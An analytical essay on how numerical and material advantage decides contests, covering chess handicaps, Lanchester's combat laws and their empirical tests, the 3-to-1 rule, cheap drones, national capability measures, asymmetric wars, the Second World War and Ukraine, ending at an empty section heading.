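Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helped develop the chess engine Komodo, estimated from experience how large a rating advantage makes up for playing without a knight. He put it at about 1,000 Elo points when the weaker player is near the level of an international master. Kaufman was rated about 2,400 and expected an even game against a player rated about 1,800 if he played without a knight, a difference of 600 points. Among average eight-year-olds, he thought the knight was worth perhaps 50 points, because they often lose pieces by accident.

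If we measure a side's strength by its material on the board, an 8 per cent advantage gives odds of about 300 to 1 among masters, so *m* is about 70. Among the eight-year-olds, *m* is only about 3.6. The same advantage in resources is therefore far more decisive when both sides know how to use it. At 60 points per doubling, an engine would need about 100,000 times as much computing power to gain the 1,000 points, but this is only a rough guide because the value of a doubling varies greatly with the level of play.

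Matches between chess engines and grandmasters test whether superhuman skill can overcome a handicap. In 2016 Komodo played four games against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, starting each with a small handicap, such as a missing pawn. It drew three and won one. Developers later trained a version of another engine, Leela, to play without a knight, and it has beaten grandmasters in fast games.

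That special training matters because an ordinary engine has learned almost nothing about games that start a knight down, and it chooses moves as if its opponent will reply perfectly. When it is losing, it may therefore pass up complicated positions in which a human would probably go wrong. As a result, handicap matches with ordinary engines underestimate how large a material disadvantage skill can overcome. But a player with few enough pieces will lose to a competent opponent even with perfect play.

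### How far games stand in for conflict

Board games measure the returns to thinking when everything else is equal. Both players see the whole board, neither can hide or call on allies, and the rules allow only one move at a time. Extra processors can only help choose that move, so the low exponents for computing power in chess and Go are poor estimates of what an army gains from extra soldiers, who can fight in several places at once.

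Real opponents can also refuse a contest they expect to lose. A weaker country may negotiate, hide its forces or fight only where its opponent's advantage matters little, while a chess player has to accept the board as it is. But skill in games has an upper limit that may not exist in war and business, because people in a real conflict can invent new weapons or change the rules.

The handicap games resemble battle more closely in that equal losses increase the stronger side's relative advantage. A chess player who is a knight ahead therefore tries to trade pieces of equal value. If each side loses 30 points of material, a lead of 39 to 36 becomes 9 to 6, and the stronger side's advantage grows from 8 to 50 per cent even if it plays no better.

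## Numbers in battle

When two armies lose equal numbers of soldiers, the larger army's relative advantage grows. It grows faster if everyone can shoot at once, because the larger army then loses fewer soldiers than the smaller one. In 1914 the English engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed combat equations that cover both cases, and military analysts still use versions of them to estimate losses.

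### Lanchester's two laws

Suppose two sides have *x* and *y* fighters left at time *t*. If every fighter can see the enemy and aim at one opponent, a side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting at it:

dx/dt = −a × y

dy/dt = −b × x

Here *a* is the number of *x*'s fighters that one *y* fighter puts out of action per hour, and *b* is the same for the other side. Dividing the first equation by the second removes time and leaves *b* × *x* × dx = *a* × *y* × dy. Adding up these small changes from the starting numbers, x₀ and y₀, gives

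b × (x₀² − x²) = a × (y₀² − y²)

Under the square law, a side's fighting strength is the effectiveness of each fighter multiplied by the square of the number of fighters, so the scaling exponent is 2.

If 2,000 fighters meet 1,000 equally good ones and fight to the end, the larger side has √(2,000² − 1,000²), or about 1,732, survivors. It loses about 268 fighters and eliminates 1,000. At first it inflicts losses twice as fast as it suffers them, and this ratio grows as the smaller side loses shooters. When the smaller side is down to 500, the larger one still has about 1,803, an advantage of 3.6 to 1.

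The linear law applies when the battle is a series of one-on-one duels, or when both sides fire into an area without seeing individual targets. In the second case, the number of hits depends on how many people are shooting and on how many targets are in the area:

dx/dt = −a × x × y

dy/dt = −b × x × y

Dividing one equation by the other now gives dx/dy = *a*/*b*, so

b × (x₀ − x) = a × (y₀ − y)

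Equally good fighters lose equal numbers, and the side with 2,000 keeps 1,000. The scaling exponent is 1.

An outnumbered side needs a greater advantage in quality under the square law than under the linear law. If 1,000 fighters face 2,000, the two sides have equal strength under the square law when *a* × 1,000² = *b* × 2,000², so the smaller side's fighters must be four times as effective. Under the linear law, they need to be only twice as effective. If they are outnumbered 10 to 1, they must be 100 times as effective under the square law and 10 times as effective under the linear law.

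Under the square law, an army is also at a disadvantage if it arrives in pieces. If 1,000 fighters meet 500 equally good ones and then another 500, they have 866 left after the first fight and 707 after the second. They destroy an army as large as their own and lose fewer than 300. Under the linear law, the two armies would wipe each other out.

### When numbers stop helping

Johnson (1989), in *Lanchester's Square Law in Theory and Practice*, lists the assumptions behind the square law. Both sides commit everyone at the start, within range of the enemy, and get no reinforcements. The fighters know where their targets are, spread their fire evenly over them and switch to a new target as soon as they hit the last one. Their effectiveness never changes. Most of these assumptions favour the larger side. In practice, if 2,000 people were shooting at 1,000, many would waste shots on targets that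 someone else had already hit.

A narrow front removes most of the advantage of numbers. If the 2,000 and the 1,000 meet in a mountain pass where only 100 from each side can fight at a time, both sides lose fighters at the same rate until the smaller one has 100 left. The larger side loses about 50 more defeating them and ends with 1,050, hardly more than under the linear law. In a pass with room for 500 from each side, it ends with 1,250. Cover has a similar effect because it forces the enemy to fire at an area instead of a person.

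Analysts later added a third possibility, the logarithmic law, in which a side's losses depend only on its own size:

dx/dt = −a × x

dy/dt = −b × y

Each side then loses a fixed share of its force per day, however many enemies it faces. This can happen even though enemies cause the losses, because a larger army is also a larger target and many of its members may be unable to fire back. For example, another thousand soldiers on a crowded road give enemy artillery more to hit without adding to their own side's fire.

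The laws differ most clearly in the losses they predict for each side. In the table, 2,000 fighters face 1,000 equally good ones until the smaller side has lost 100.

| Law | A side's losses grow with | Losses of the larger side | Effectiveness the smaller side would need to lose only the same share of its force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | the enemy's numbers | 48 | 4 times |
| Linear | both sides' numbers | 100 | 2 times |
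| Logarithmic | its own numbers | 200 | equal |

### Ants and a computer game

Biologists can test these ideas more cleanly than historians because they can choose how many fighters meet and on what ground. In *Complex battlefields favor strong soldiers over large armies in social animal warfare*, Lymbery, Webber and Didham (2023) tested a theory of Nigel Franks and Lucas Partridge, who predicted in 1993 that open ground would favour large armies, which can surround their enemies, and that ground full of obstacles would favour strong individuals.

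The researchers began with the strategy game *Age of Empires II*, which had not been programmed with Lanchester's laws. *Ant warfare* (2023), their own account, reports that a small army of Teutonic Knights could defeat up to 50 of the weaker Two-Handed Swordsmen on an open map. Nine Knights could defeat up to 70 on a map where water funnelled the attackers into narrow gaps.

The researchers then put 20 Australian meat ants in a plastic container with up to 200 Argentine ants. Meat ants are much larger and always win one-on-one. Fewer meat ants died when the container had narrow wooden strips glued to its floor than when the floor was bare. The result supports the predicted direction of the effect but does not show that the ants' strength in the open grew as the square of their numbers.

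OIST's *Ant societies rose by trading individual protection for collective power* reports that, in a study of more than 500 ant species, those with thinner armour tended to live in larger colonies. Armour takes up between 6 and 35 per cent of an ant's body volume and requires scarce nutrients, so a colony that uses less of it can raise more workers. Fighting is only one possible reason for the pattern, since large colonies also benefit from foraging together.

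### Losses in real battles

In 1962 Daniel Willard tested Lanchester's laws on land battles fought between 1618 and 1905. He compared the two sides' losses using an equation equivalent to

own losses / enemy losses = E × (enemy numbers / own numbers)^g

where *E* reflects the difference in effectiveness. The exponent *g* should be about 1 under the square law, 0 under the linear law and −1 under the logarithmic law. Willard expected a value between 0 and 1, because a large battle consists of many small fights of both kinds. He got values between −0.27 and −0.87, mostly around −0.5. At −0.5, an army with twice its enemy's numbers loses 1.4 times as many soldiers as the enemy does.

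*The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare* (Fain, 1977) repeats the calculation for 60 engagements in Italy in 1943 and 1944. Its text assigns 0 to the square law and 1 to the linear law, which does not fit the equation printed below. Johnson used 157 mock battles at the US Army's National Training Center, where lasers and sensors recorded the hits. Johnson also cites Robert Helmbold's estimate from 92 historical battles.

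| Analyst | Battles | Exponent *g* |
|---|---|---|
| Willard | land battles, 1618–1905 | mostly around −0.5 |
| Helmbold | 92 historical battles | −0.37 |
| Fain | 60 engagements in Italy, 1943–44 | −0.59 |
| Johnson | 157 training battles, 1987–88 | −0.91 |

All four estimates are closer to the linear or logarithmic law than to the square law, even the one from the training battles, which came closer than most real battles to Lanchester's conditions of aimed fire at visible targets. Johnson attributes the departure from the square law to suppression, in which soldiers under fire take cover instead of shooting back, and to the difficulty of directing a whole unit's fire.

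Commanders' choices could also produce these exponents even if every battle followed the square law. Suppose attackers fight only when they have just enough troops for an even contest. They attack equally effective defenders in the open at 1 to 1, and both sides lose the same number. They attack dug-in defenders, who are nine times as effective, at 3 to 1. Each of these defenders does nine times the damage of an attacker, but there are three attackers for every defender, so the attackers lose three times as many soldiers. An analyst who compared only headcounts and losses would find that three times the numbers went with three times the losses and get a *g* of exactly −1. The same happens if every battle follows the linear law. If commanders match their forces to the enemy only roughly, the estimate falls between −1 and the true value.

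One of Fain's results supports this explanation. When Fain replaced headcounts with a measure of combat power that included weapons, terrain, defences and sometimes morale, the exponent changed from −0.59 to +0.47, which is between the linear and square laws. But hindsight can bias such a measure. The fit was also poor in both cases, as headcounts accounted for about 7 per cent of the variation in loss ratios and combat power for about 9 per cent.

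Another problem is that many soldiers in a large army may never get into action. In a 1966 study of the American Civil War, Herbert Weiss found that the larger side tended to lose relatively few soldiers in small battles, as the square law predicts, but relatively many in battles with more than 15,000 troops on both sides. *How Important are Superior Numbers?* (Kirkpatrick, 2021) found that, in the same war, the loss ratio was inversely proportional to the ratio of numbers effectively engaged. By this rule, if an army of 60,000 gets only 20,000 soldiers into action against 30,000, it should lose 1.5 times as many as its enemy.

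The square law predicts this relationship, but only for the soldiers who fight. Kirkpatrick concludes that the number of units matters less than their ability to get into action. A larger army may not get the advantage the law predicts if most of its extra soldiers are not fighting.

### Following a battle day by day

Daily records allow a more direct test, because analysts can check how losses change as the two armies shrink. In 1954 J. H. Engel applied this test to the 1945 battle of Iwo Jima, in which American forces captured a small island in 36 days. Stymfal repeated it with modern computing in *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law Using Battle of Iwo Jima* (2022). The Americans landed about 73,000 troops in stages, against 21,500 Japanese defenders. In the best-fitting version of the square law, each defender was about five times as effective as each attacker.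 Under that law, the defenders would have needed to be about 11.5 times as effective to match an army 3.4 times as large.

The square law accounted for 99.4 per cent of the variation in American troop numbers, compared with 94 per cent for the logarithmic law and 90 per cent for the linear law. Stymfal also found many other combinations of exponents that exceeded 99 per cent, so the close fit is not strong support for the square law. Several formulas can follow a curve that falls fairly smoothly, especially when the analyst chooses each side's effectiveness to fit the data. The daily records also cover only the American side, so the Japanese numbers between the start and end of the battle come from the model itself.

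Evidence from the Inchon–Seoul campaign of the Korean War was similarly inconclusive. In *Validating Lanchester's square law and other attrition models*, Hartley and Helmbold (1995) found that a model of the campaign as a single square-law battle with constant effectiveness did not fit the data. A model of three successive square-law battles, each lasting six or seven days, did fit, but so did a model of three periods in which each side lost a constant number of soldiers per day. They regarded the square law as neither proved nor disproved.

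Better data did not settle the question. *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (Lucas and Turkes, 2004) used detailed daily figures for both sides of two huge Second World War battles. None of the three laws fitted well, and none consistently did better than the others. Many versions of the equations fitted about equally well, which explains why earlier analysts of the Ardennes reached different answers from much the same records.

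Unsurprisingly, one formula does not fit a whole campaign, since over several weeks armies receive reinforcements, rest, run short of ammunition and move from open fields into towns. The square law could describe an hour of tank fire even if it does not describe a month of fighting. But using it to forecast a large war means extrapolating from a theory that historical land battles have not confirmed.

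### Who wins, and the 3-to-1 rule

The historical record is more useful for predicting who wins. In *Finding the Important Factors in Battle Outcomes*, Yigit (2000) analysed a collection of 660 battles from 1600 to 1982 and concluded that the force ratio was a valid predictor of the result. The Dupuy Institute, which studies historical combat data, published similar figures for two other collections in *The U.S. Army Three-to-One Rule versus 243 Battles 1600-1900* (2019) and a companion article from the same month on twentieth-century engagements. The table combines some of their categories and shows the share of battles the attacker won.

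| Attackers per defender | 1600–1900, 243 battles | 1904–1991, over 650 engagements | 1600–1982, 543 of Yigit's battles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 | 54% | 39% | 51% |
| 1 to 1.5 | 56% | 55% | 49% |
| 1.5 to 2 | 63% | 59% | 61% |
| 2 to 2.5 | 50% | 71% | 62% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 57% | 83% | 66% |
| 3 or more | 71% | 74% | 68% |

Yigit's significance tests do not establish the link, because Yigit treats a measure of how well the model fits as a test of whether numbers matter. The counts are better evidence. Attackers won 72 of 106 battles when they had at least three times the defenders' numbers, and 74 of 144 when they had no advantage in numbers. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large. But the collections probably share many battles, so the three columns are not independent tests.

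In the twentieth-century engagements, the attacker's odds of winning rose roughly in proportion to the force ratio up to about 3 to 1, which corresponds to a decisiveness of about 1. They then stopped rising for a while. Attackers with four to six times the defenders' numbers won only 65 per cent of the time, perhaps because commanders assembled such forces against the strongest positions. Some of these attackers also made only small probing attacks. Attackers with more than eight times the defenders' numbers won all 22 engagements.

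Numbers can therefore help predict who wins without predicting losses. Lawrence (2009), in *Comparing Force Ratios to Casualty Exchange Ratios*, plotted the two ratios for the 243 earlier battles and 628 later engagements and found no clear relationship in either group. He argues that the link is indirect, because numbers are one of several things that decide who wins, and how a side wins then affects the losses.

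For example, suppose 3,000 attackers lose 600 soldiers taking a hill from 1,000 defenders. If the defenders retreat in good order after losing 200, the attackers' losses are three times the defenders'. If the attackers surround the hill and capture everyone, the attackers' losses are 0.6 times the defenders', because these collections count prisoners as casualties and the defenders have lost all 1,000. The force ratio and the winner are the same in both cases. A larger army can also win with heavier losses than its enemy because it has more soldiers left at the end.

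The figures also contradict a common military rule of thumb. According to a US Army manual, a defender outnumbered three to one had a 50 per cent chance of success. In all three collections, attackers with a three-to-one advantage won about 70 per cent of the time or more, and attackers won about half the time even when numbers were roughly equal.

Other versions of the 3-to-1 rule concern losses, and Lawrence found that they contradict each other. A 1958 manual implied that, at 3 to 1, the attacker would lose a third as many soldiers as the defender. Under a 1967 manual that applied only to tanks, both sides' losses would be equal. In a 1992 analysis from RAND, a research organisation that often works for the US military, each side would lose the same share of its force, so the attacker would lose three times as many soldiers as the defender. Only one of the 628 modern engagements came close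 to the RAND version.

These results don't mean that an average army could attack an equal one and expect to win half the time. Yigit notes that a battle usually happens only if both sides think they have a chance, so attackers without superior numbers tend to have some other advantage. In the Arab–Israeli war of 1973, attackers won 11 of the 15 battles in which they had fewer troops than the defenders, but only two of the 11 in which they had at least 1.5 times as many. Yigit attributes this to Israel's control of the air and the quality of its army. It may still be sensible for a commander with no such advantage to seek three times the enemy's numbers.

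The rule also depends on which of Lanchester's laws applies. Fain estimated that defenders in fortified positions inflicted losses almost three times as effectively as their attackers. For an even fight, the attackers would need to outnumber the defenders by about 3 to 1 under the linear law, but only by about 1.7 to 1 under the square law.

### Cheap drones and missiles

The balance between numbers and quality has become a practical question for armed forces, because a small drone can now hit a target accurately for a few thousand dollars. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, uses both Lanchester's laws and the salvo equations of the naval officer Wayne Hughes to explain the effect of cheap drones in Ukraine. Salvo equations describe attacks that arrive in waves. In their simplest form,

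hits = weapons that arrive on target − weapons the defence can stop

with a minimum of zero. Suppose a base can shoot down 20 drones before it has to reload. A raid of 20 achieves nothing, a raid of 25 scores 5 hits and a raid of 50 scores 30. Doubling the raid from 25 to 50 therefore multiplies the hits by six. Once the attacker has saturated the defences, returns become nearly proportional, and going from 500 drones to 1,000 raises the hits from 480 to 980. Timing matters as much as the total. Five separate raids of 20 would do no damage if the base could reload between them, while a single raid of 100 would score 80 hits.

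How long the defender can keep reloading depends on cost. An interceptor for the American Patriot system costs around $4 million, according to EurAsian Times. C-UAS Hub reports that Pettyjohn and Campbell's research for *Countering the Swarm*, a 2025 Center for a New American Security report, found that US troops had at times used interceptors costing millions of dollars against drones worth roughly $50,000. At those prices, 1,000 drones cost $50 million, and one Patriot interceptor for each would cost $4 billion, or 80 times as much.

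A defender should also compare the price of the interceptor with the damage it prevents. Spending $4 million to save a $100 million radar is worthwhile, no matter how little the drone cost. Relying on expensive interceptors becomes a losing strategy when they run out, or when the attacker can send enough drones to force the defender to use them on targets of little value. Guns, jamming and cheaper interceptors can reduce the imbalance, though many of them protect only a small area.

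Ukraine has used cheap drones on a large scale. Small Wars Journal counted more than 9,500 strike missions by Ukraine's drone forces at ranges above 25 kilometres during part of 2026, including 2,359 at 1,500 to 2,000 kilometres. Attacks on Russian supply routes in occupied territory mostly used a $5,000 drone. US forces used an estimated $3.1 billion of munitions in the first 100 hours of their 2026 campaign against Iran, enough to buy 620,000 of these drones. But these drones can't carry a heavy warhead into a deep bunker. The count of Ukrainian missions also doesn't measure how many hit anything.

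Ukraine's Operation Spider Web depended more on surprise and close range than on numbers. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security services launched 117 drones at Russian bomber bases from compartments hidden in commercial trucks, according to Defense.info's *Strategic Assessment* (2026). The trucks carried the drones close to bases spread over several time zones, where the defenders did not expect them. A much larger number of drones launched from Ukraine might have done less damage.

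The most explicit case for quantity comes from a January 2026 RAND report, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026). It recommends that the US military look for ways to use AI that take advantage of mass and deception, among other things. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable* describes the report's example of 300 excellent robotic fighters against 950 simpler ones. Each excellent aircraft is nine times as effective as a simpler one, about the advantage that the report gives Germany's Me 262 jet over the American P-51 in 1945. Under the square law, three times the numbers, or 900 aircraft, would cancel out that advantage, so the 950 would win with about 304 left.

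The larger force could also cost less. The report estimates that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would. If each of the 300 better aircraft cost as much as a J-20, the 950 simpler ones would cost about two-thirds as much in total. Autonomous aircraft also need no pilot training, and an air force can store them for years.

This conclusion depends heavily on the square law. If one aircraft is nine times as effective as another, the simpler one is the better buy under the square law if it costs less than a third as much, but under the linear law it must cost less than a ninth as much. At a price 4.7 times lower, the simpler aircraft is the better buy only under the square law. Under the linear law, beating the 300 more effective aircraft would take more than 2,700 of the simpler ones, at nearly twice the cost.

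There are arguments for applying either law to air combat. Terrain doesn't force aircraft through narrow passes, and long-range weapons let many aircraft attack the same target, which favours the square law. But Burdette and colleagues also expect AI to improve deception, with swarms of decoys and false radio traffic. An air force that can't tell aircraft from decoys can't concentrate its fire as the square law requires. The square law also assumes that survivors keep shooting. A drone that destroys itself when it hits its target attacks only once, so a stock of such drones is more like ammunition than an army, and its returns beyond saturation should be closer to proportional.

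Armies can also respond by spreading out. Yigit found that although weapons became far deadlier over the past four centuries, daily casualty rates generally fell, partly because troops took up much more space. According to Small Wars Journal's *Killer Drones* (2026), a 2026 American Enterprise Institute report argues that cheap drones now make dispersion necessary again, but that scattered forces depend on data links the enemy can attack.

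Cheap drones may give more help to the side with fewer soldiers and ships. Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution* that large quantities of them could allow the United States to defeat a major power whose forces outnumber its own. The United States would first have to build that many. The Pentagon's Replicator programme planned to field thousands of low-cost autonomous systems by August 2025 but delivered only hundreds, according to a Congressional Research Service study reported by DroneXL (2026).

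## Numbers and wealth in whole wars

A country can lose many battles and still win a war if it replaces its soldiers and weapons faster than the enemy destroys them. Population, industry and money therefore matter more over a whole war than in a single battle. But a government must also be willing to commit these resources, and its army must use them well.

### Measuring national strength

Most researchers who study war measure strength with the Composite Indicator of National Capability, or CINC. *The Balance of Power and War* lists its six components: military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, energy consumption, total population and urban population. A country's score is the average of its shares of the world total for each component. A country with 20 per cent of the world's people, 10 per cent of its urban population, 15 per cent of its military personnel, 5 per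 cent of its military spending, 10 per cent of its iron and steel production and 12 per cent of its energy consumption would score 0.12. To compare two countries, researchers usually divide one country's score by the sum of both scores to get the capability ratio.

Half of the components count people, so a large, poor country can score highly even if it can't equip or feed a modern army. According to a RAND study of national power, some indexes also ranked the Soviet Union and Iraq as significant powers, but the Soviet Union collapsed from within and Iraq proved ineffective in war.

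Gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year, takes better account of wealth. It still treats a billion people who produce $1,000 each as equal to 100 million who produce $10,000 each. The political scientist Michael Beckley argued in *The Power of Nations* (2018) that the second country is much stronger. The first has to spend most of its output on keeping its people alive, which leaves little for weapons or campaigns abroad. As a rough measure of what is left over, he multiplied GDP by GDP per head. If *N* is the population and *y* is output per head, then

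strength = (N × y) × y = N × y²

This measure is proportional to population and to the square of income per head, so doubling the population at the same income per head doubles it, and doubling income per head quadruples it. In the example, the smaller country is ten times as strong as the larger one by this measure.

The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that China's economy in 1870 was nearly twice the size of Britain's, but that Britain produced six times as much per person. Beckley's measure rates Britain about three times as strong as China that year, which fits the history of the period better than GDP does. It fits the First Opium War less well. Britain won that war in 1842, yet on Maddison's figures for 1820, even Beckley's measure rates China more than twice as strong as Britain.

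### How well resources predict the winner

In *Military Power* (2004), the political scientist Stephen Biddle checked the usual measures against the outcomes of twentieth-century wars. The side with more soldiers won about half the time. Economic size was the best measure, but the side with the larger economy still won only about six times in ten. Even that result may be due to chance, because wars between states are rare. The Correlates of War project, which publishes the CINC scores, counts only 95 between 1816 and 2007, and guessing the winners of that many wars by coin toss could easily be right anywhere from 40 to 60 per cent of the time.

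Biddle argues that results depend heavily on how armies use their forces. Since the First World War, modern weapons have destroyed troops who advance in the open. Successful armies spread out, use cover, move in small groups while others pin the enemy down with gunfire, and defend in depth with reserves behind the front. In Operation Goodwood in July 1944, Britain sent three armoured divisions against German defences in Normandy after one of the heaviest air bombardments of the war. The Germans were heavily outnumbered but defended in depth. The British gained about seven miles, lost several hundred tanks and did not break through. Biddle still holds that an army that can survive modern firepower benefits from being larger.

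Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, tested the capability ratio on militarised disputes, which include threats and border clashes as well as wars. They found it "barely better than random guessing" at predicting the outcome. They then used machine learning to build a score from the same underlying data, and it predicted outcomes about ten times better. This suggests that the six components hold useful information about who will win, and that averaging them into one number loses much of it.

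A score that predicts disputes ten times better than the capability ratio may still predict them poorly. Most militarised disputes end without a clear winner, so a forecaster who always predicts a stalemate is usually right. If the capability ratio removes 2 per cent of that forecaster's error, a score ten times better removes 20 per cent and leaves 80 per cent. Disputes are also a harder test than wars, because a country that would easily win a war may still back down over a fishing boundary it hardly cares about.

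Beckley tested his measure on two centuries of wars and disputes, and reported that it predicted the winner more often than GDP or CINC. He also compared pairs of rival great powers in which one side had more total resources and the other had more left over per person, such as China and Japan before 1945. The side with more left over per person usually prevailed. These cases support his argument about wealth, but they are few, and he chose them knowing how they ended.

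### When the much weaker side wins

Some of the clearest cases where these measures fail to predict the winner are wars between very unequal opponents. In *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (1975), Andrew Mack argued that France lost Algeria and the United States lost in Vietnam, despite overwhelming military superiority, because such wars matter far more to the weaker side. The insurgents were fighting for survival but could not invade France or the United States, so the stronger countries fought limited wars that competed with everything else their citizens wanted. The insurgents could win without defeating the larger army if they held out until the public or politicians on the other side gave up.

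Mack called a side "weak" if it could not threaten the enemy's homeland, and counted it as "winning" if it achieved a political aim, even after losing most of the battles. He explained how a strong country can lose, but his cases can't be used to estimate how often that happens, because most of them were wars that the stronger side had lost.

*How the Weak Win Wars* (Arreguín-Toft, 2001) covers 197 conflicts between 1800 and 1998, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences. Nieman Watchdog, in an article that extends the count to 2003, reports that the stronger side had on average ten times the power of the weaker one, measured by armed forces and population. The weaker side still won nearly 29 per cent of the time.

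The French Ministry of Defence's *How the Weak Win Wars. A theory of asymmetric conflict* (2013), a reading note on the later book of the same name, gives the results by period. The last column shows the decisiveness, *m*, that would produce each result if the stronger side always had exactly ten times the power.

| Period | Conflicts | Won by the stronger side | Won by the weaker side | Implied decisiveness |
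|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 88% | 12% | 0.87 |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 80% | 20% | 0.59 |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 65% | 35% | 0.27 |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 49% | 51% | about 0 |

The fall from 88 to 49 per cent is unlikely to be due to chance. But the weaker side won the majority of conflicts after 1950 by only 22 to 21, so its true win rate could be well above or below half.

These exponents are low partly because Arreguín-Toft defines power as the number of soldiers multiplied by the number of inhabitants. A side with 3.2 times the soldiers and 3.2 times the inhabitants therefore counts as ten times as powerful. In such a war, decisiveness measured against the number of soldiers alone would be twice the figure in the table. The definition also leaves out wealth and foreign help, such as the weapons North Vietnam received from the Soviet Union and China.

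Arreguín-Toft attributes the results to the two sides' strategies. A direct strategy attacks the enemy's armed forces, while an indirect one, such as guerrilla warfare, attacks the enemy's will to fight. The stronger side won 76 per cent of the time when both sides used the same kind of strategy, but the weaker side won 63 per cent of the time when they used opposite kinds. In Vietnam, for example, American forces were equipped to destroy an army in battle, but the guerrillas mostly avoided battles they couldn't win.

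Strategy adds less to a forecast than these percentages suggest. Someone who always picked the stronger side would be right about 71 per cent of the time. The percentages imply that the two sides used the same kind of strategy in nearly nine conflicts out of ten. Picking the weaker side in the rest would raise the accuracy only to about 74 per cent. The weaker side also chooses its strategy to suit its circumstances. Guerrilla warfare is more attractive to people who have forests to hide in and neighbours willing to feed them, and those advantages may contribute as much to victory as the strategy does.

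Whether a war counts as a win can also depend on when it is judged. In its description of Arreguín-Toft's book, the Belfer Center treats the American war in Afghanistan as a victory won within a few months in 2002, but the Taliban retook the country in 2021. These percentages also have no category for draws, so a war with no clear result has to count as a win for one side.

### Soldiers per inhabitant

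Armies fighting insurgents often base their troop numbers on the size of the population they have to protect, because they may not know how many insurgents there are. The US Army's 2006 counterinsurgency manual recommended at least 20 soldiers and police for every 1,000 inhabitants. For Iraq's population of about 27 million at the time, this meant 540,000. The United States had about 170,000 troops there at the peak in 2007, so Iraqi forces had to provide most of the rest.

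Jeffrey Friedman's *Manpower and Counterinsurgency* (2011) tested this rule against 171 campaigns since the First World War. Campaigns with more troops per inhabitant in the area where they fought succeeded more often, but the effect was small and uncertain. He found no support for the threshold of 20 per 1,000 or for several other rules of thumb. Going from 15 to 25 troops per 1,000 might help somewhat, but there is no sign that the chance of success jumps at some point in between.

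Friedman's measure leaves out national wealth and total population, which makes it a better test of numbers in the field than Arreguín-Toft's. It can still understate the value of extra soldiers, because governments tend to send more troops to places where they are losing. If a government sends 5 soldiers per 1,000 inhabitants to quiet provinces and 25 to violent ones, the provinces with more soldiers may do worse even though every soldier helps. Success is also hard to define in such wars, because an army may suppress a rebellion for ten years without removing its causes.

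### Mass in the Second World War

The Second World War is the strongest case for mass, because the main powers committed a very large share of their resources. The economic historian Mark Harrison estimated that the Allies' combined GDP was about twice that of Germany, Italy, Japan and their partners in 1942, and more than three times as large in 1944. From 1942 to 1944, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union built more than four times as many tanks as the three main Axis powers and over two and a half times as many combat aircraft.

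In *The Economics of World War II* (1998), Harrison argued that better military preparation allowed Germany and Japan to win early victories against opponents with greater resources. They needed to win the war quickly. After the Soviet Union survived the invasion of 1941 and the United States entered the war, the outcome depended on which side could better replace its losses, and the larger economies won.

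A simple calculation shows why a long war favours the larger producer. If a country builds *P* tanks a month and loses a share *d* of its tanks each month, its stock moves towards

stock = P / d

whatever it started with. Suppose one country has 5,000 tanks and builds 500 a month, while its opponent has 2,000 and builds 2,000 a month. Both lose 10 per cent of their tanks each month. The first country's stock stays at 5,000. The second overtakes it within two months, has about 15,000 tanks after a year and approaches 20,000. The initial advantage matters only if it can end the war quickly, as Germany's did in 1940, when France fell in six weeks although the Allies had more tanks.

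A country can build more weapons than an enemy with a larger economy. In 1942 the Soviet economy was smaller than Germany's because Germany had occupied much of Soviet industry and farmland, but the Soviet Union built about 24,000 tanks and self-propelled guns while Germany built about 6,000. Soviet factories concentrated on a few simple designs, and the government diverted so many resources from civilians that most poor countries would probably have collapsed doing the same. American trucks, food and metals also let the Soviet Union put more of its own workers into making weapons and fighting. Harrison considered the Soviet Union an exception, because poor countries generally found it much harder than rich ones to sustain a large war effort.

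Historians can't isolate how much production contributed to the Allied victory, because the Allies also broke enemy codes, improved their tactics and benefited from serious German and Japanese mistakes. But the Axis would have needed a large and lasting advantage in quality to make up for those ratios, and its early advantage shrank as its opponents learned.

### Ukraine

When Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, it had more than three times Ukraine's population and about nine times its GDP. By Beckley's measure, it was more than 20 times as strong. Many analysts expected Kyiv to fall within days, but Ukraine drove the Russians back from the capital. At the end of 2025, Russia held about a fifth of the country, and Ukraine was still fighting in 2026.

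National totals poorly predicted the size of the forces that fought. Russia invaded with fewer than 200,000 troops and did not call up reservists until September. Ukraine mobilised at once and had several hundred thousand people under arms by the summer. When it recaptured most of the Kharkiv region that September, it outnumbered the thin Russian forces there.

Military spending follows a similar pattern. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that in 2024 Russia spent $149 billion on its armed forces, or 7.1 per cent of its GDP, while Ukraine spent about $65 billion, or 34 per cent. Russia's economy was then about 11 times as large as Ukraine's, but it spent only 2.3 times as much on its military. Hirshleifer's paradox of power predicts this smaller gap in spending. Foreign weapons narrowed the gap further, although a dollar buys more shells and soldiers in Russia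 than in most of the countries that supply Ukraine.

Ukraine's donors together have more than 20 times Russia's GDP. The Kiel Institute counted about €267 billion in aid to Ukraine from all donors between 2022 and 2024, including financial and humanitarian help. That is around 0.2 per cent of the donors' combined GDP a year. Even a small increase in that share would have been worth more to Ukraine than a large change in its own economy.

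The number of soldiers has still mattered greatly. In June 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research organisation, estimated that Russia had suffered about 950,000 killed and wounded and Ukraine close to 400,000. Russia had lost about 2.4 soldiers for each one that Ukraine lost, but as a share of its pre-war population Ukraine had lost about one and a half times as many. A larger country can keep fighting for a long time while losing far more soldiers than its opponent. Russia could also keep replacing its losses by offering volunteers large payments, while Ukraine struggled to find enough infantry.

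### Small forces that conquered large states

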